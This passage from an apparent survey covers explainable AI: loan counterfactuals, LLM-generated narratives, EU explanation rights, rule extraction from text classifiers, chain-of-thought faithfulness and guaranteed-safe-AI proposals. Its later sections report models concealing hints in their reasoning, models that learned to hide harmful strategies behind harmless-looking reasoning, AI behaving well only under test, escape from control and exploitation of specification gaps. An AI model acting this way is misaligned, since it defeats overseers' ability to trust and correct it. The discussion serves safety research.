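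Searching only among features that people can change would address this, but the fictional provider used almost the same restriction to hide discrimination. Although explanations that mention sex do not help applicants decide what to do next, applicants may need them to contest the decision. A bank could give both kinds of explanation, clearly labelled.

Even good advice from a counterfactual is only about changing the model's output. For example, applicants with a savings account may repay more often because careful people tend to open one. Opening an account might then get someone a loan without making them any more likely to repay it, and they could default. Martens and Provost distinguished between explaining how a model works and explaining how the world works. A counterfactual explains how the world works only if the model has captured real causes, and the search for counterfactuals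 does not check whether it has.

### Turning explanations into stories

Many people find a list of changed features hard to interpret. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), Martens and colleagues in Antwerp and elsewhere therefore used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to turn explanations into short narratives. Their software puts the prediction and its explanation into a prompt, and GPT-4 writes the text. The explanation is either a counterfactual or a set of SHAP values, which divide the model's score among the features. For example, a temporary contract might contribute −0.3 and a high income +0.2.

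The researchers tested the narratives in four surveys. According to *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), the SHAP stories were substantially easier to understand, and both lay people and experts preferred them. Applicants benefit from explanations they can understand, but these results don't show that the stories are accurate, and a fluent story can make a wrong explanation more persuasive.

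A language model may also add reasons of its own. From a SHAP value of −0.3 for a temporary contract, it might write that the bank's model refused the loan because temporary workers are more likely to lose their income. The SHAP value shows only that the contract lowered the score. *How good is my story?* (2024) proposes automatic measures of whether a narrative is faithful to the explanation behind it. Added assumptions can't be compared with any SHAP value, so the paper explores indirect measures such as perplexity, which is how surprising a language model finds the text. A false assumption could still score well on perplexity if it is a familiar one.

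Later work has tried to make the texts more like stories. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) gives the language model four rules: the text must have a beginning, middle and end, state causes and effects explicitly, read fluently, and use varied vocabulary with active verbs. The rule about causes seems risky, because neither SHAP values nor counterfactuals contain the mechanism needed to follow it. If a narrative is based on a counterfactual, anyone with access to the model can at least test that counterfactual. Counterfactuals are harder to define for text generated by a language model, since there is no single class to flip.

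### What European law requires in late 2026

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of a customer who had been denied a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation, and that people must be able to understand which procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. It added that telling them how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to giving them a counterfactual, might be enough.

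Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right. People can ask for an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's right, this right can also apply when a person makes the final decision. Annex III of the Act lists the systems covered, which include most credit scoring of individuals.

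It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that the EU published in July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its date did not change, but it covers only high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that the right has no practical effect before December 2027.

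The amended Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. Even before the Omnibus, AlgoSoc published an opinion piece arguing that Article 86 might have limited practical effect because it overlaps with the GDPR and covers only high-risk systems.

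A counterfactual alone would probably not satisfy Article 86. The woman the bank refused could learn that a slightly higher income and a permanent contract would have been enough without learning that her sex had counted against her, which is surely one of the main elements of the decision. She would also not learn whether a bank employee had reviewed the model's output. But neither law requires a particular kind of model, so a bank may keep its black box as long as it can explain the decisions adequately.

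## Explaining models that read text

A loan application might have a few dozen named features, but a doctor's note or a prompt can have hundreds of words whose meaning depends on their order. Users of a model that reads text might ask which words mattered, what rule the model generally follows, or why it gave a particular patient a high risk. Researchers in Ghent and Antwerp have worked on all three questions, mostly with networks that are tiny by current standards.

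### Which parts of the text mattered

In 2018, many language systems read words letter by letter. In *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction*, Godin, Demuynck and colleagues (2018) at Ghent asked whether such networks learn grammar by themselves. They trained networks to predict features such as the gender and number of single Finnish, Spanish and Swedish words. In the Spanish adjective *económicas*, for example, linguists attribute "feminine" to the *a* and "plural" to the *s*, but the researchers didn't give the networks this information.

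To see which letters a network relied on, they used contextual decomposition, a method by Murdoch and colleagues that they extended to convolutional networks. It splits every value z inside the network into two parts:

z = β + γ

Here β comes from the letters under study and γ from everything else. Additions and multiplications by weights are easy to split between the two, but a ReLU unit, which turns negative numbers into 0, is harder. Suppose the chosen letters contribute 3 to a unit and the other letters −1, so the unit outputs 2. If we add the chosen letters first, they raise the output from 0 to 3, and the others lower it by 1. If we add the others first, the output stays at 0 until the chosen letters raise it to 2. The method averages over the two orders, attributing 2.5 to the chosen letters and −0.5 to the others. The β at the last layer is the chosen letters' contribution to the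 score for, say, "feminine".

The researchers checked the method by adding an artificial letter to some words. When this letter perfectly revealed the right answer, the decomposition always ranked it first. They then compared the decomposition with linguists' analyses of 755 word-feature pairs. Among sequences of neighbouring letters, the decomposition ranked the linguists' choice first or second in 76% to 93% of cases, depending on the language and network.

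The networks had therefore learned many of the patterns that linguists describe, but they combined evidence for and against each prediction instead of applying strict rules. For example, the Spanish verb *gusta* ("likes") ends in *a*, which counts towards "feminine", but the stem *gust* counts against it, and the network correctly predicts no gender. This may not be how the network usually avoids the mistake, because across 243 such words the difference in negative evidence between correct and incorrect predictions was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

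Agreement with linguists is also an imperfect test of an explanation. For the Finnish *olivat* ("were"), one network relied mostly on the *v* instead of the *i* that marks the past tense, yet its prediction was correct. An explanation that highlights the *v* may accurately describe how the network made its prediction, even though a linguist would point to the *i*.

Longer texts cause further problems. According to *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, methods that score single words break up terms such as "chronic kidney disease", and methods that use random sampling can give different results when rerun. Contextual decomposition also needs the network's weights, which companies keep secret for the strongest current language models.

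### Counterfactuals for prompts

Antwerp's counterfactual method doesn't need the model's weights. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) extended it from models that classify web pages to models that generate text. Instead of a class, they use a second model's score of the output for one property, such as toxicity. They run each prompt many times because its output can vary. An explanation is a minimal set of words or sentences in the prompt that, when replaced with underscores, moves the overall score past a threshold.

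For instance, the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" led GPT-2, an early language model, to write mostly negative stories. Without "horrible", the average story was positive, though many were still negative. A user who wanted almost no negative stories would need a different threshold and might get a different explanation, or none.

In a larger test, two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B, wrote news stories from headlines, and a classifier labelled each story as politically right-leaning or not. For a headline about RFK Jr. challenging Trump to a debate, 8 out of 10 stories from each model were labelled right-leaning. Hiding "RFK" reduced this to 3 for Llama. For OLMo, hiding "Trump" reduced it to 0, but hiding "to" reduced it to 1. The word "to" seems unlikely to make a story right-leaning, so the underscores that replaced hidden words may have disrupted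 the headline so much that hiding almost any word had an effect.

Ten runs are also very few. Suppose a headline produces right-leaning stories 60% of the time and none of its ten words affects that rate. Each word would still have a 17% chance of passing the test (fewer than five right-leaning stories in ten runs), and there would be an 84% chance that at least one of the ten passed.

Taken together, though, the explanations did identify words that influence a story's political leaning. New headlines with many of the most frequently identified words led to right-leaning stories 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. Replacing those words with synonyms lowered the share to 31.4%. The results for toxicity were less convincing. Prompts built from words in the explanations produced toxic text 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for prompts built from words picked at random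 from the worst prompts.

The method needs only prompts and outputs, so it should also work with current models, but it can take a lot of computation. With 100 runs per word, a 100-word prompt requires 10,000 runs before the search tries any combinations.

### Which rule the model follows

A list of important words doesn't show how a model combines them. Walter Daelemans's group in Antwerp therefore learned if-then rules from trained networks. This resembles inductive logic programming, except that the rules have to reproduce the network's answers, right or wrong. Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018), in *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, explained a network that sorted newsgroup posts into medicine, space, electronics and cryptography. Their method has four steps:

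1. For each post, calculate how the score of the predicted topic changes with each word.
2. Mark each word 1 if it supports that topic, −1 if it counts against it, and 0 if it is absent.
3. Keep the 1,000 most informative words.
4. For each topic, search for rules that reproduce the network's predictions.

One rule assigns a post to electronics if the word "circuit" supports the prediction, and it was right for all 32 posts it covered. Another rule, which is harder to understand, assigns a post to electronics if "use" supports the prediction and "just" counts against it.

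The rules' fidelity to the network's predictions, measured as an F1 score, was 0.80. They rarely assigned a post to a topic that the network hadn't chosen, but they missed almost a third of the network's choices. The score overstates their fidelity because the researchers tested the rules on the same posts they learned them from. The rules also depended heavily on the search settings. For electronics and cryptography, rule sets that scored almost equally well shared only about half their rules. Any one set may therefore be only one of several ways to describe the network.

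Sushil, Suster and Daelemans (2021), in *Contextual explanation rules for neural clinical classifiers*, applied an improved method to networks that detect sepsis in hospital notes. It uses phrases of up to four words, possibly with gaps, so that a rule can distinguish "infection" from "no infection". It also learns the rules from one set of notes and tests them on another. The preprint, *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020), reports these results:

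| Texts | Number of rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial notes, labelled by a known rule | 2 to 49 | 98% to almost 100% |
| Discharge notes | 16 | 97.9% |
| Other hospital notes | 196 | 77.3% |
| Texts with positive or negative sentiment | 87 | 80.2% |

The rules for discharge notes showed that the network relied on the word "sepsis", which appeared in 70% of the septic patients' notes. A developer can use this finding to remove such mentions and retrain the network. Although the rules had high fidelity to the network, the network's own F1 score for septic patients was only 0.41. On the other hospital notes, which seldom mention sepsis directly, that score fell to 0.27, and the rules were longer and less faithful.

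The highest fidelity scores may also be misleading. The rules test how strongly a phrase supported the class that the network predicted, not whether the phrase occurs in the note. If "infection" always points towards sepsis, it supports the prediction when the network predicts sepsis and counts against it otherwise. A rule could then match the network's prediction just by checking whether the phrase supported it or counted against it. This might be how just two rules reproduced one of the networks almost perfectly, while 825 rules based only on which phrases occurred had a fidelity of 61.7% on discharge notes. A doctor also can't apply the more faithful rules to a note without running the network first.

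Like contextual decomposition, this method needs the network's weights. It also needs a fixed set of classes, so it could explain a language model that sorts notes into septic and non-septic, but not one that writes a free-form assessment.

### Why a patient received a prediction

Thomas Demeester's group in Ghent instead built medical knowledge into the model, using a Bayesian network, a graph whose arrows usually run from causes to effects. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given its direct causes. In *Clinical Reasoning over Tabular Data and Text with Bayesian Networks* (Rabaey, Deleu and colleagues, 2024), a general practitioner specified how the season affects pneumonia and colds, and how these affect five symptoms. The researchers generated 5,000 fictional patients from this network and had GPT-3.5 write a note about each one's symptoms. They removed fever and pain from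 the patients' tabular records, so that only the notes contained them.

Average precision, where 1 is perfect, measured how well each model ranked patients by their risk of pneumonia. The Bayesian network scored 0.09 without the patient notes and 0.75 with neural text classifiers added to read them. An ordinary neural network with the same information scored 0.66.

A doctor can inspect what each classifier found and see how the Bayesian network combined the results. But one classifier estimates the probability of pneumonia directly from the note, and performance dropped sharply when the researchers removed this link. Fever and pain affect the prediction through that classifier, so the doctor can't see what they contributed, even though they account for most of the improvement.

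Rabaey, Tench and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-level Information Extraction by Consistent Integration of Textual and Tabular Evidence*, made the symptoms themselves the target. One text classifier per symptom reads the note, and a Bayesian network estimates the same symptom from the patient's record. Suppose the record suggests a probability of 0.3 and the classifier 0.8. Treating the classifier's output as uncertain evidence gives:

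0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

A consistency node then combines this result with the classifier's estimate again. It has learned from the training data which of the two to rely on when they disagree. In the paper's example, a patient has pneumonia and asthma, and the note describes shortness of breath without using the medical term. The classifier gives this symptom a probability of 63%, the Bayesian network raises it to 78%, and the consistency node raises it to 89%. A doctor can see that the patient's record raised the symptom's probability, but not why the classifier arrived at 63%.

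The improvement was small on 2,000 simulated test patients. With the largest training set, average precision for pain rose from 0.861 with the text classifier alone to 0.874. A neural network that simply received both kinds of data reached 0.868. When the researchers randomly deleted about half of the sentences describing symptoms, the gain was larger, from 0.752 to 0.772.

The record should help most when a patient has a symptom that the note doesn't mention. For pain, the Bayesian network alone was much better than the text classifier in these cases, but with the largest training set the combined model was no better than the classifier. The classifier had learned that unmentioned symptoms are almost always absent, and its confident predictions outweighed the evidence from the record.

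Rabaey and colleagues acknowledge that they tested on only one simulated dataset, whose structure matched their Bayesian network exactly. A current language model could replace the small text classifiers, much as in PL-Guard, and would probably read the notes better.

### Extracted and built-in rules compared

A built-in rule is completely faithful to the step it covers, because the model uses it to calculate the answer. In the Ghent models, that step starts only after the classifiers have read the note. An extracted rule covers everything from the text to the decision, but it only imitates the network and may be wrong about a particular case.

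Extracting rules from a network doesn't change its accuracy as long as the network still makes the decisions. Replacing the network with the rules can lower accuracy considerably, as on the sentiment task, where it fell from 84% to 71%. Building in the doctor's knowledge improved pneumonia diagnosis, but a wrong graph could make predictions worse. The Antwerp and Ghent results are based on different tasks and measures, so they don't show which approach is more accurate.

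A doctor can change later predictions by correcting a probability in the Bayesian network, but editing an extracted rule doesn't change the model it was extracted from. Extraction can, however, reveal that the model follows a rule nobody intended, such as looking for the word "sepsis".

### Whether written reasoning counts as an explanation

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It is easy to read and requires no extra method. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a chain of thought isn't enough to explain a model without further tests. They require that each step affect the answer, the answer depend on the reasoning, no important influence be missing, and the steps be logically sound.

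One way to test whether a model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer is to put a suggested answer in the prompt and see whether the model mentions it. In experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, even though the hints often changed the answer. Another study examined the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model partly used something like a lookup table for numbers of about that size, but when asked for its method, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

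*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) found similar problems with medical questions, where some explanations were misleading about which evidence had mattered. The method changes one piece of information in the question, measures the effect on the answer, and compares that effect with what the explanation implies was important.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge research suggesting that tests with hints can overstate the problem, and incomplete reasoning can still be informative. On hard problems, a model may need the written steps to reach the answer, which makes them more likely to be its real reasons. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that models trained to reason are substantially more faithful than others. Newer models may also do better than the old ones in these experiments. But in one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, models trained to produce harmless-looking reasoning learned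 to hide their harmful strategies instead of giving them up.

Many papers nevertheless treat written reasoning as a true account of how the model worked. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and it put 21.7% in this group. Among medical papers, which they also checked by hand, the share was 40% (14 of 35). A hospital could test such reasoning much as it would test a counterfactual, by changing the symptom described as decisive and running the model again.

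## Using neurosymbolic designs for safety guarantees

Changing one symptom and rerunning a model can expose a false explanation, but no number of such tests can prove that a system will never do serious harm. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want developers of the most dangerous AI systems to provide that kind of assurance, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants must. They worry, among other things, that systems more intelligent than people could escape human control. Such a system might recognise a test and behave well only during it.

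### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal is a family of methods with the same basic procedure:

1. Engineers build a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
2. They write a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects and how likely a violation may be. Ideally, the public has a say in how much risk is acceptable.
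3. A verifier combines the two and produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.
4. While the system runs, a monitor compares observations with the world model. If they disagree, a simpler backup controller takes over.

Suppose a car with a camera approaches a red light. A small ProbLog program can serve as the world model:

```
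0.02::camera_misses.
0.1::cross_traffic.
crash :- camera_misses, cross_traffic.
```

The specification is that the probability of a crash at a red light must not exceed 0.001. ProbLog calculates this probability as 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, so the car doesn't meet the specification. The engineers add a second camera that misses 5% of red lights, and the car now crashes only if both cameras miss the light. The probability falls to 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0001, a tenth of the limit.

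This result did not require anyone to understand the network behind either camera. Dalrymple and colleagues allow the AI system to remain a black box, but they want people to be able to read and audit the world model. This use of interpretability differs from explaining a network's decisions, and logic programs suit it well.

Flemish groups build tools that could serve for each part:

| Part | Types of tool | Flemish examples |
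|---|---|---|
| World model | Probabilistic programs | ProbLog, DeepProbLog |
| Specification | Logical rules, constraints, automata | Safety rules in ProbLog, CPMpy, NeSyA |
| Verifier | Model checkers, theorem provers, verifiers for trees and networks | Veritas, proof logging for constraint solvers |

A model checker is a program that calculates whether a modelled system can reach a forbidden state, or how likely it is to do so. The Leuven shield combines all three parts on a small scale, but it usually checks only one step ahead and doesn't enforce a limit on total risk.

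Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide. Their scale for specifications runs from 0 to 7, where level 4 is a specification written in logic, with neural networks that recognise the concepts in it. DeepProbLog's neural predicates have the same design and the same weakness. A reasoning shortcut could make the proof valid for the wrong concept.

A strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8 or higher out of 10. Veritas reaches level 9 because it can prove properties outright, such as that a higher income never lowers a loan applicant's score. But it has no world model, so it can't prove that the bank's loans won't ruin borrowers financially.

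The scale for world models runs from 0 to 5, and a ProbLog program that experts have fully audited would be at level 3. The paper places hand-written models at level 4 or 5, which seems too generous because level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics, and the epidemic simulators it mentions have no such proof.

### Safeguarded AI changes course

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British research agency ARIA. Dalrymple launched the programme, which runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. The original plan was to show that powerful AI could do valuable work through a verified "gatekeeper", and so persuade the world to allow such AI only behind gatekeepers.

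ARIA has since dropped most of that plan. In November 2025, it cancelled the programme's machine learning track, for which it had set aside £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than expected, so the abilities the track was meant to develop would probably soon exist anyway. ARIA moved the money to software tools for modelling and proof.

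ARIA then cancelled a second round of funding for uses such as energy networks and clinical trials. The first round had supported nine research teams across the UK, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Those teams could still finish their projects. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* states that events had disproved one of the programme's hypotheses, that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

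Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple, who remains an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. This is a sensible response to AI-assisted hacking, but it is also a retreat. A verified firewall protects a power grid from attackers of any kind, but it doesn't guarantee anything about how an AI system that people have chosen to use will behave.

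Eight new projects share £22 million. They range from containing AI agents, which is closer to the original aim, to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA has also kept a call open for further teams, with £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. These teams must write important software with machine-checked proofs of its security, and ARIA will have a separate team try to break it. Those attacks should be a better test than anything the programme has produced so far. One of the programme's featured teams interviewed more than 80 people about medicine supply chains and built mathematical models of the chains. The models are useful groundwork but do not yet provide a guarantee.

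### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, is pursuing another approach at LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) worry that imitating people or learning to win their approval might lead an AI system to pick up goals that nobody gave it. They propose a Scientist AI that would only estimate how likely statements are to be true.

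The predictor's training data would separate claims from facts. If someone writes online that a drug is harmless, the data record that this person made the claim on that date. The predictor has to estimate separately the probability that the drug is harmless. Training rewards the predictor for explaining the data and never for what happens after it answers.

Before the system releases an answer, the predictor also estimates the probability of harm with and without it. The system withholds the answer if

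log-odds(harm if it answers) − log-odds(harm if it abstains) > α

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)) and α is a chosen limit. If answering raises the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, the difference is about 0.70. A system with a limit of 0.5 would therefore stay silent.

A predictor with a hidden goal could underestimate the harm to advance that goal. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that these patterns are rare among all possible predictors and that nothing in training favors them.

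Suppose a disaster requires 20 answers that all understate a risk, and each does so with probability 0.1. The probability that all 20 do is 10^−20 if the errors are independent, but 0.1 if they all come from the same mistaken belief. A neural network uses the same weights for every answer, so related errors are plausible, and the assumption that training won't favour a dangerous combination needs testing. LawZero's team has proposed experiments to test it, according to *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

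The proof also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents built around the predictor. It measures harm by what the data support, so a danger that the data don't reveal could go undetected. Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but don't provide a complete algorithm for it. Their argument for Scientist AI is serious, but nobody has yet demonstrated the design's safety in practice.

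Scientist AI resembles probabilistic logic in how it handles hard questions. A second component proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the predictor averages over whether they are true. ProbLog similarly adds up the probabilities of possible worlds, but it does so exactly and with rules that people can read, while Scientist AI relies on a neural network to relate sentences to one another. It can show a user the intermediate statements, but the user still has to trust that the network's interpretation of them matches their own.

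### Flemish groups are not visibly involved

No Flemish group appears to take part in either programme. ARIA lists 22 theory teams, none with a leader from Leuven, Ghent or Antwerp, though a Flemish researcher could belong to a team without leading it. Leaders based outside Britain were evidently eligible, since three work in Pisa and Tallinn. Neither the guaranteed safe AI paper nor LawZero's has an author with a Flemish affiliation.

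ARIA's research and the Leuven group's are close enough in subject for cooperation. One of ARIA's theory projects, for example, studies quantitative predicate logic as a foundation for verified machine learning, which is close to the Leuven work on fuzzy and probabilistic logic. Inria's *Améliorer mutuellement IA et méthodes formelles pour concevoir des systèmes fiables* (2026) describes FRAIME, a similar French project with Mitsubishi Electric that aims to give AI outputs mathematical guarantees and to use AI to speed up proof software. The Leuven group's nearest link to this field is probably the Swedish forum on neurosymbolic foundations.

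### Where the guarantees could fail

The most obvious objection is that nobody can model the world well enough. In the two-camera example, ProbLog treated the cameras' failures as independent. If low sun blinds both at once, the probability of a crash is back at 0.002, twice the limit, which the calculation does not show.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most 0.001 at each step. A plan that is provably safe in the model is then safe in reality with a probability of at least 90% over 100 steps, but the guarantee falls to 37% over 1,000. Because people's behaviour is hard to predict, the model can allow for a range of human actions, and the verifier has to check all of them. This reflects the uncertainty but can make the system useless. For example, a car that must be safe whatever pedestrians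 do could never drive past someone standing on the pavement.

They also argue that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would show that accurate world models are possible. This is their weakest reply, because the system's model might be inside a network that nobody can read, and causing one disaster takes less knowledge than ruling out all of them. Their better point is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them. An engineer could read the program above, for example, and ask about the sun. The objection is therefore serious for a general assistant but much less so for a firewall or a medical pump, whose surroundings are limited.

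A specification can also fail to capture the harm it is meant to prevent. "Never give harmful advice" has no precise definition, and a measurable substitute may stop matching actual harm once a capable system optimises for it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting by proving narrow properties, such as that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain pathogens. They also point out that it can be easier to write a specification for a whole car, such as avoiding collisions, than for its image recognition.

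Both suggestions are good, but they don't help with a chatbot that talks to people about their health, money and relationships. The paper adds that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal target, which is a fair defence of the research programme but doesn't make the problem smaller. A proof may even make a bad specification more dangerous, because people will rely on the proof. This seems the hardest objection to answer, since more computing power alone won't reveal what a specification leaves out.

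Verifiers can only analyse networks far smaller than modern language models. But when a language model's output is a formal object, such as a program or a timetable, the verifier can check the output instead, and the size of the network doesn't matter.

For a network that controls equipment directly, Ammann's programme aims to use neural certificates, which are hard to find but easier to check. A simple example, which needs no neural network, is a controller that must keep the water level in a tank from rising above 10 metres. The certificate can be the statement "the level is at most 8 metres". If that is true at the start, and no single step can take the level from 8 metres or less to more than 8, the water will never rise above 10 metres. In harder cases, a network learns the certificate, and a small trusted program checks it. Even in the tank example, the check has to cover every level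 up to 8 metres, so the difficulties of verifying the controller remain, but it only has to consider one step instead of all future steps.

Physical systems can violate assumptions that no one thought to state. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues propose hardware that provably detects tampering, along with the monitor and backup controller from the basic procedure. They also suggest guarantees that expire after a fixed period, so a system must pass verification again. These measures should catch many failures that develop slowly. They help less if the first sign of trouble is the accident itself, or if the monitor's sensors have also failed.

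Verified software has nevertheless held up well in practice. HACMS, an American military research programme, tested it on real vehicles, including a helicopter that could carry a crew. Verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks. But the first version of seL4 took a lot of work, about 20 person-years and more than 200,000 lines of proof.

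### What cheap proofs change

De Raedt told Demers in 2025 that it would be "cool" if language models could do real logical reasoning with guarantees, but that this was "not happening yet". It is now happening in mathematics. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's language model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* the day after its release in November 2026.

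The guarantee comes from the checker, so it holds however many mistakes the language model makes. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker. Using a neural network to search and a logical program to accept or reject the results is arguably the most successful neurosymbolic design so far. It owes little to the probabilistic logic that De Raedt's group develops. It also offers verifiability without interpretability, because nobody needs to read the 17 million lines.

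AI-written proofs are also reaching ordinary software. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that the company Harmonic used its AI agent Aristotle to fix bugs in a library for arithmetic with very large numbers and to prove that a faster version was equivalent to the original. If such work becomes routine, the labour that went into seL4 will no longer be a good reason to leave important software unverified. The formal verification company Galois is developing a benchmark, funded by ARIA, to test how well AI reasons about code and where it fails.

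Most new software has neither a short, agreed statement of what it should do nor an older version to serve as a specification, and a full specification can be longer than the code. By contrast, mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis states, and the statement is short enough for them to check that the Lean version matches it. Harmonic's faster library had the old one as its specification, although a proof of equivalence would also preserve any mistakes left in the original.

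Even a simple task can be specified incompletely. Suppose an engineer asks for a program that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI system could prove that it does. Requiring the output to contain the same values as the input rules this program out, but another could still turn 3, 3, 1 into 1, 3. The specification must also require each value to appear as often as it does in the input.

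This limits a benefit that Dalrymple expects for training. A proof checker is harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of software tests, because the proof has to cover every input, not just the tested ones. But a system that can't fake a proof can still exploit a gap in the specification. Ammann accepts that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and the programme is funding tools that help people examine both.

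AI could also help here by looking for inputs on which two candidate specifications disagree, such as the list 3, 3, 1, and asking the engineer which result is right. That would probably catch many mistakes in software. But AI can't settle how much risk a hospital should accept or whose interests count, so ARIA also funds six teams with backgrounds in fields such as law, economics and philosophy.

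### Looking inside the network instead

The alternative to surrounding a network with logic is to work out how it produces its output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability break a network's internal activity into patterns, many of which match concepts that people recognise. They can then change a pattern and see whether the output changes, which is better evidence of how the network works than the model's own explanation. For example, this research showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it adds numbers was inaccurate.

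This work has a large advantage over most of the neurosymbolic systems from Leuven and Ghent because it applies to the language models that people use. It can also reveal problems that nobody had thought to specify. PL-Guard can surround a language model with rules, but those rules don't show what happens inside the model.

But interpretability research can't yet offer a guarantee. The patterns researchers find account for only part of a large model's computation, and an explanation of one answer may not apply to the next. Failing to find a dangerous goal is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't have one. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a more ambitious approach, in which software would extract a readable procedure from the network and a verifier would prove properties of that procedure. This may be practical for small networks, but nobody has come close to doing it for a whole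 modern language model.

They expect that writing a readable model of the world will often be easier than extracting a readable procedure from a network. They give the example of chess, whose rules fit on a page, while a program that plays it well does not. This supports using logic for games, firewalls and machines with known physics. The argument is less persuasive for a general assistant, because the model would have to include how people respond to what the assistant tells them. For such systems, partial insight into the network may be more useful than a proof about a model that leaves out most of what matters.
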